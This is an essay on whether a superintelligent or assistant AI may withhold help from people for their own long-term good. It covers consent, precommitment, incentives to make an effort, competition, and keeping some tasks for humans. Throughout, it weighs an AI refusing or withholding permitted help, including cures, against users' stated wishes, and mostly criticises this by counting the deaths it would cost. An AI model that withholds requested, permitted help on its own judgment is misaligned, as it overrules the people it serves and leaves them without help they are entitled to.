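A system that withholds help for your own good is paternalist even if its judgment is excellent. Laukkonen and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by distinguishing guidance a user has agreed to from guidance someone else imposes. A user could ask for a system that simply obeys, or for one that holds them to their long-term aims. Communities could write their own standards and leave arrangements they disliked. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity and use it with a general-purpose model.

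Consent gets complicated when people change their minds. Suppose the teacher tells her machine in January never to plan her lessons, even if she begs. In March she is exhausted and begs. If the machine gives in, the January instruction was useless, and if it refuses, it overrules an adult who is telling it what she wants. She could agree in January to a waiting period, so that a request in March takes effect after two days. That would protect her from an impulse and still leave her in charge, though it would be a bad rule for someone whose circumstances had changed overnight.

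Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may resist what a person wants for the sake of that person's long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. *Who's in Charge?* argues that developers should treat values as something each person must discover, instead of training assistants to have a fixed set of good values. But discovering one's values takes time and some freedom from pressure, and a system designed to protect those conditions already relies on a judgment about what people need.

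In a comment on his essay *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky wrote that adults are very rarely justified in removing choices from other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. He made an exception for parents and thought things might be different for minds far beyond human ones. He has also said he is quite ready to accept that a benevolent superintelligence may decline to offer certain choices, and that nobody calls gravity a tyrant for not letting people float into space.

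Declining to offer something interferes less than forbidding it. If a machine won't write your novel, you can still write it or ask a friend. But this defense is much weaker when the machine is the only possible source of help. Withholding help is also a choice, unlike the limits set by the laws of physics, so a patient who dies because a superintelligence withheld a cure has grounds for complaint against it.

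### The price in lives

Tuberculosis kills roughly 1.2 million people a year, although antibiotics can usually cure it. Suppose a superintelligence could end these deaths but waits ten years so that people can solve the problem themselves. If the annual number of deaths stays the same, 12 million people die. If human efforts reduce that number by 5 percent a year, about 9.6 million still die. If 100,000 doctors and scientists had a more meaningful decade as a result, 12 million deaths would amount to 120 for each of them.

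A general policy of restraint would do far more harm. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent half of these deaths, ten years of waiting would result in 300 million preventable deaths. Anthropic makes the same point about much weaker systems when it writes that being unhelpful is never trivially safe, and that AI agents could help defeat diseases that have afflicted people for thousands of years.

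An aligned system could practice restraint and still provide cures. A reader of *Free to Optimize* suggested that the new rules should deal with the worst problems, such as illness, accidental death and asteroids, and then leave people to have fun. This seems right, though incomplete. A world without tuberculosis still leaves people free to decide how to live. Restraint is easiest to defend when the person who goes without help also benefits from the effort, as when someone learns the piano.

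However, many useful human activities also protect other people. If human drivers kill people who would have survived with machines driving, the pleasure of driving isn't a private matter. Fixed rules can also fail to cover something important, such as a new disease. The superintelligence would then have to let people die or break its promise not to intervene. If it kept a general exception for emergencies, people would again have to guess what it counted as one.

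### Difficulty with an off switch

Restraint is supposed to give people a reason to try, but whether it does depends on how likely they think a rescue is. Suppose a student has to practice to pass an exam, and she counts the effort of practicing as a loss of 3 points and failing as a loss of 10. If she thinks a machine will rescue her from failing with probability *p*, her expected loss from skipping practice is 10(1 − *p*). This is more than 3 only if *p* is below 0.7, so if she thinks a rescue is more likely than that, she has no practical reason to practice.

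A kind machine will find it hard to keep *p*, the chance of a rescue, low. Before the exam, it wants the student to believe that she is on her own. Once she is about to fail, it is too late to practice, and rescuing her seems kindest. She can foresee this, so she expects to be rescued. Yudkowsky's fixed rules avoid the problem because people would know that pleading makes no difference. The calculation also assumes that she dislikes practicing. If she enjoys it, she has a reason to practice no matter how likely a rescue is.

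People who enjoy a challenge may enjoy it less if they can always get out of it. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky imagines a computer game with a corridor that leads past every enemy straight to the goal. A player who never takes the corridor still knows, with every shot, that there was an easier way. One reader of the essay played *Skyrim* on a hard setting and found it more satisfying overall, but felt tempted to make it easier after every difficult battle. Another mentioned *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, where players can get around almost every obstacle through the ventilation system.

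These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is. The essay also draws on research suggesting that people are less satisfied when they have more options, but one reader pointed to later work that found no significant effect. Outside video games, people still climb mountains that have cable cars. Mountaineers' companions would think less of an ascent by cable car, and chess tournaments ban computers. So a group can often keep an activity difficult by agreeing on rules, even where a person alone would struggle to resist the easy way.

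One reader of *Free to Optimize* said that knowing the rules were easier than an independent life would take away all motivation to work. The reader also wanted to leave the game occasionally and rest somewhere easier, since people can despair. Both wishes are understandable, but a superintelligence could hardly satisfy both.

Some options are dangerous even if people almost always refuse them. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, summarizes Yudkowsky's argument that it is dangerous to live where a single failure of resolve can lead to permanent addiction or a bad change to one's own brain. If the chance of giving in is one in 10,000 each day, the chance of giving in at least once over 50 years is 1 − 0.9999^18,250, or about 84 percent. Yudkowsky's remedy is to make people acquire dangerous powers through their own effort. Someone who wanted to rewire their brain would first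 have to learn neuroscience, and might become wiser along the way. But this would favor people with a talent for neuroscience, and a depressed patient who needed the same technique shouldn't have to rediscover it.

### Refusing help alone

Competition would make it hard for people to decide for themselves how much help to accept. Someone who takes ten hours to write a report unaided will earn little if everyone else uses a machine to write one in an hour. Mitelut and colleagues expect people who use AI to outcompete those who avoid it at most tasks, including jobs and eventually politics, so that people who avoid AI to protect their agency lose agency as a result. Competition between firms and countries adds to this pressure.

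An aligned superintelligence could make it easier to refuse machine help by giving everyone a good income whatever they produced. A writer who worked slowly without machines would then lose customers but could still keep her home. She would also lose influence if people who used machines wrote all the laws and won all the arguments, and money wouldn't make up for that. Private refusal therefore works best where nobody is competing, as in cooking for one's family, and worst where one person's decision to use a machine changes what everyone else has to do.

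### Making people more capable

People could use the machine to improve themselves instead of limiting it. Better memory and reasoning might let them follow its explanations and notice its mistakes, and nobody would have to die to preserve human independence. Mitelut and colleagues ask whether taking part in a society full of superhuman systems will require people to use technology that predicts the effects of actions. Enhancement would also give people harder and more interesting things to do.

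Improving human ability might still not close the gap with machines. If the two started equal, and human ability doubled every ten years while machine ability doubled every year, machines would be 512 times as capable after a decade. People wouldn't need to keep up completely, since checking a solution is often easier than finding it. But they might also have to slow the machines down, or merge with them so thoroughly that it became unclear who was supervising whom.

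Enhancement could also change the values it was meant to protect. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky suggests that people might want to improve themselves slowly. This would give them time to notice whether they still cared about the same things. But they would fall behind anyone who went faster, so it would be hard to choose this pace alone. And if people needed a superintelligence to redesign their brains, they would be trusting it with more than if it only graded their essays.

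### Keeping some things for people

A society could agree to leave certain tasks to humans, such as voting, serving on juries or teaching young children. A law that applied to everyone would solve the problem of the slow writer, because nobody within the country could gain an advantage by handing those tasks to a machine. People would also keep practising some abilities, including the judgment they need to supervise machines. The law would be less paternalistic than a machine choosing to help less, because the people affected would make the decision. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest assemblies of citizens chosen by lot to express what different groups value. Such assemblies could help identify which tasks to reserve for humans.

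The harm from helping less depends on the task. Suppose human juries wrongly convict 2 percent of the people they try and machines would wrongly convict 0.5 percent. Over 100,000 trials, keeping human juries would convict another 1,500 innocent people. Some citizens might accept this because they think only people should send other people to prison, but the 1,500 wouldn't have individually agreed to it. A society could instead let machines review every conviction and leave the verdict to the jury. That would save many of the 1,500, though jurors might soon stop disagreeing with the machine.

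A rule reserving some activities for humans would also be hard to enforce. A juror could secretly consult an AI at home, and a country that reserved its laboratories for humans would fall behind one that didn't. The rule is easier to defend for sports, local traditions and other activities where human mistakes do little harm to others, but those activities do the least to keep people in control of their future.

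### Not building it

The remaining option is not to build a superintelligence at all. Economies and governments would still need people, at least if people also stopped short of building machines that could replace most workers. People wouldn't have to rely on a superintelligence continuing to treat them well. Waiting would also be easier to reverse than building, because people could still build a superintelligence later but might be unable to get rid of one that already existed.

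If superintelligence were banned, people it would have saved would die. If less capable AI could deliver four fifths of the medical benefit, only one fifth would be lost, but nobody knows whether it could. The ban would also need to hold in every country with enough computing power, for as long as people wanted to wait. Enforcing it would require inspections and penalties, which could themselves concentrate power.

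If alignment is uncertain, waiting could also save lives by reducing the risk of human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of reduction saves 80 million lives in expectation, without counting future generations. That is far more than the 12 million deaths from ten more years of tuberculosis, but less than the 300 million if a superintelligence would have prevented half of all deaths. In the second case, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by almost four percentage points to save more lives than it lost. Someone certain that alignment would succeed couldn't use this argument for waiting, and would have to say how many deaths they would accept to keep people in charge of their own future.
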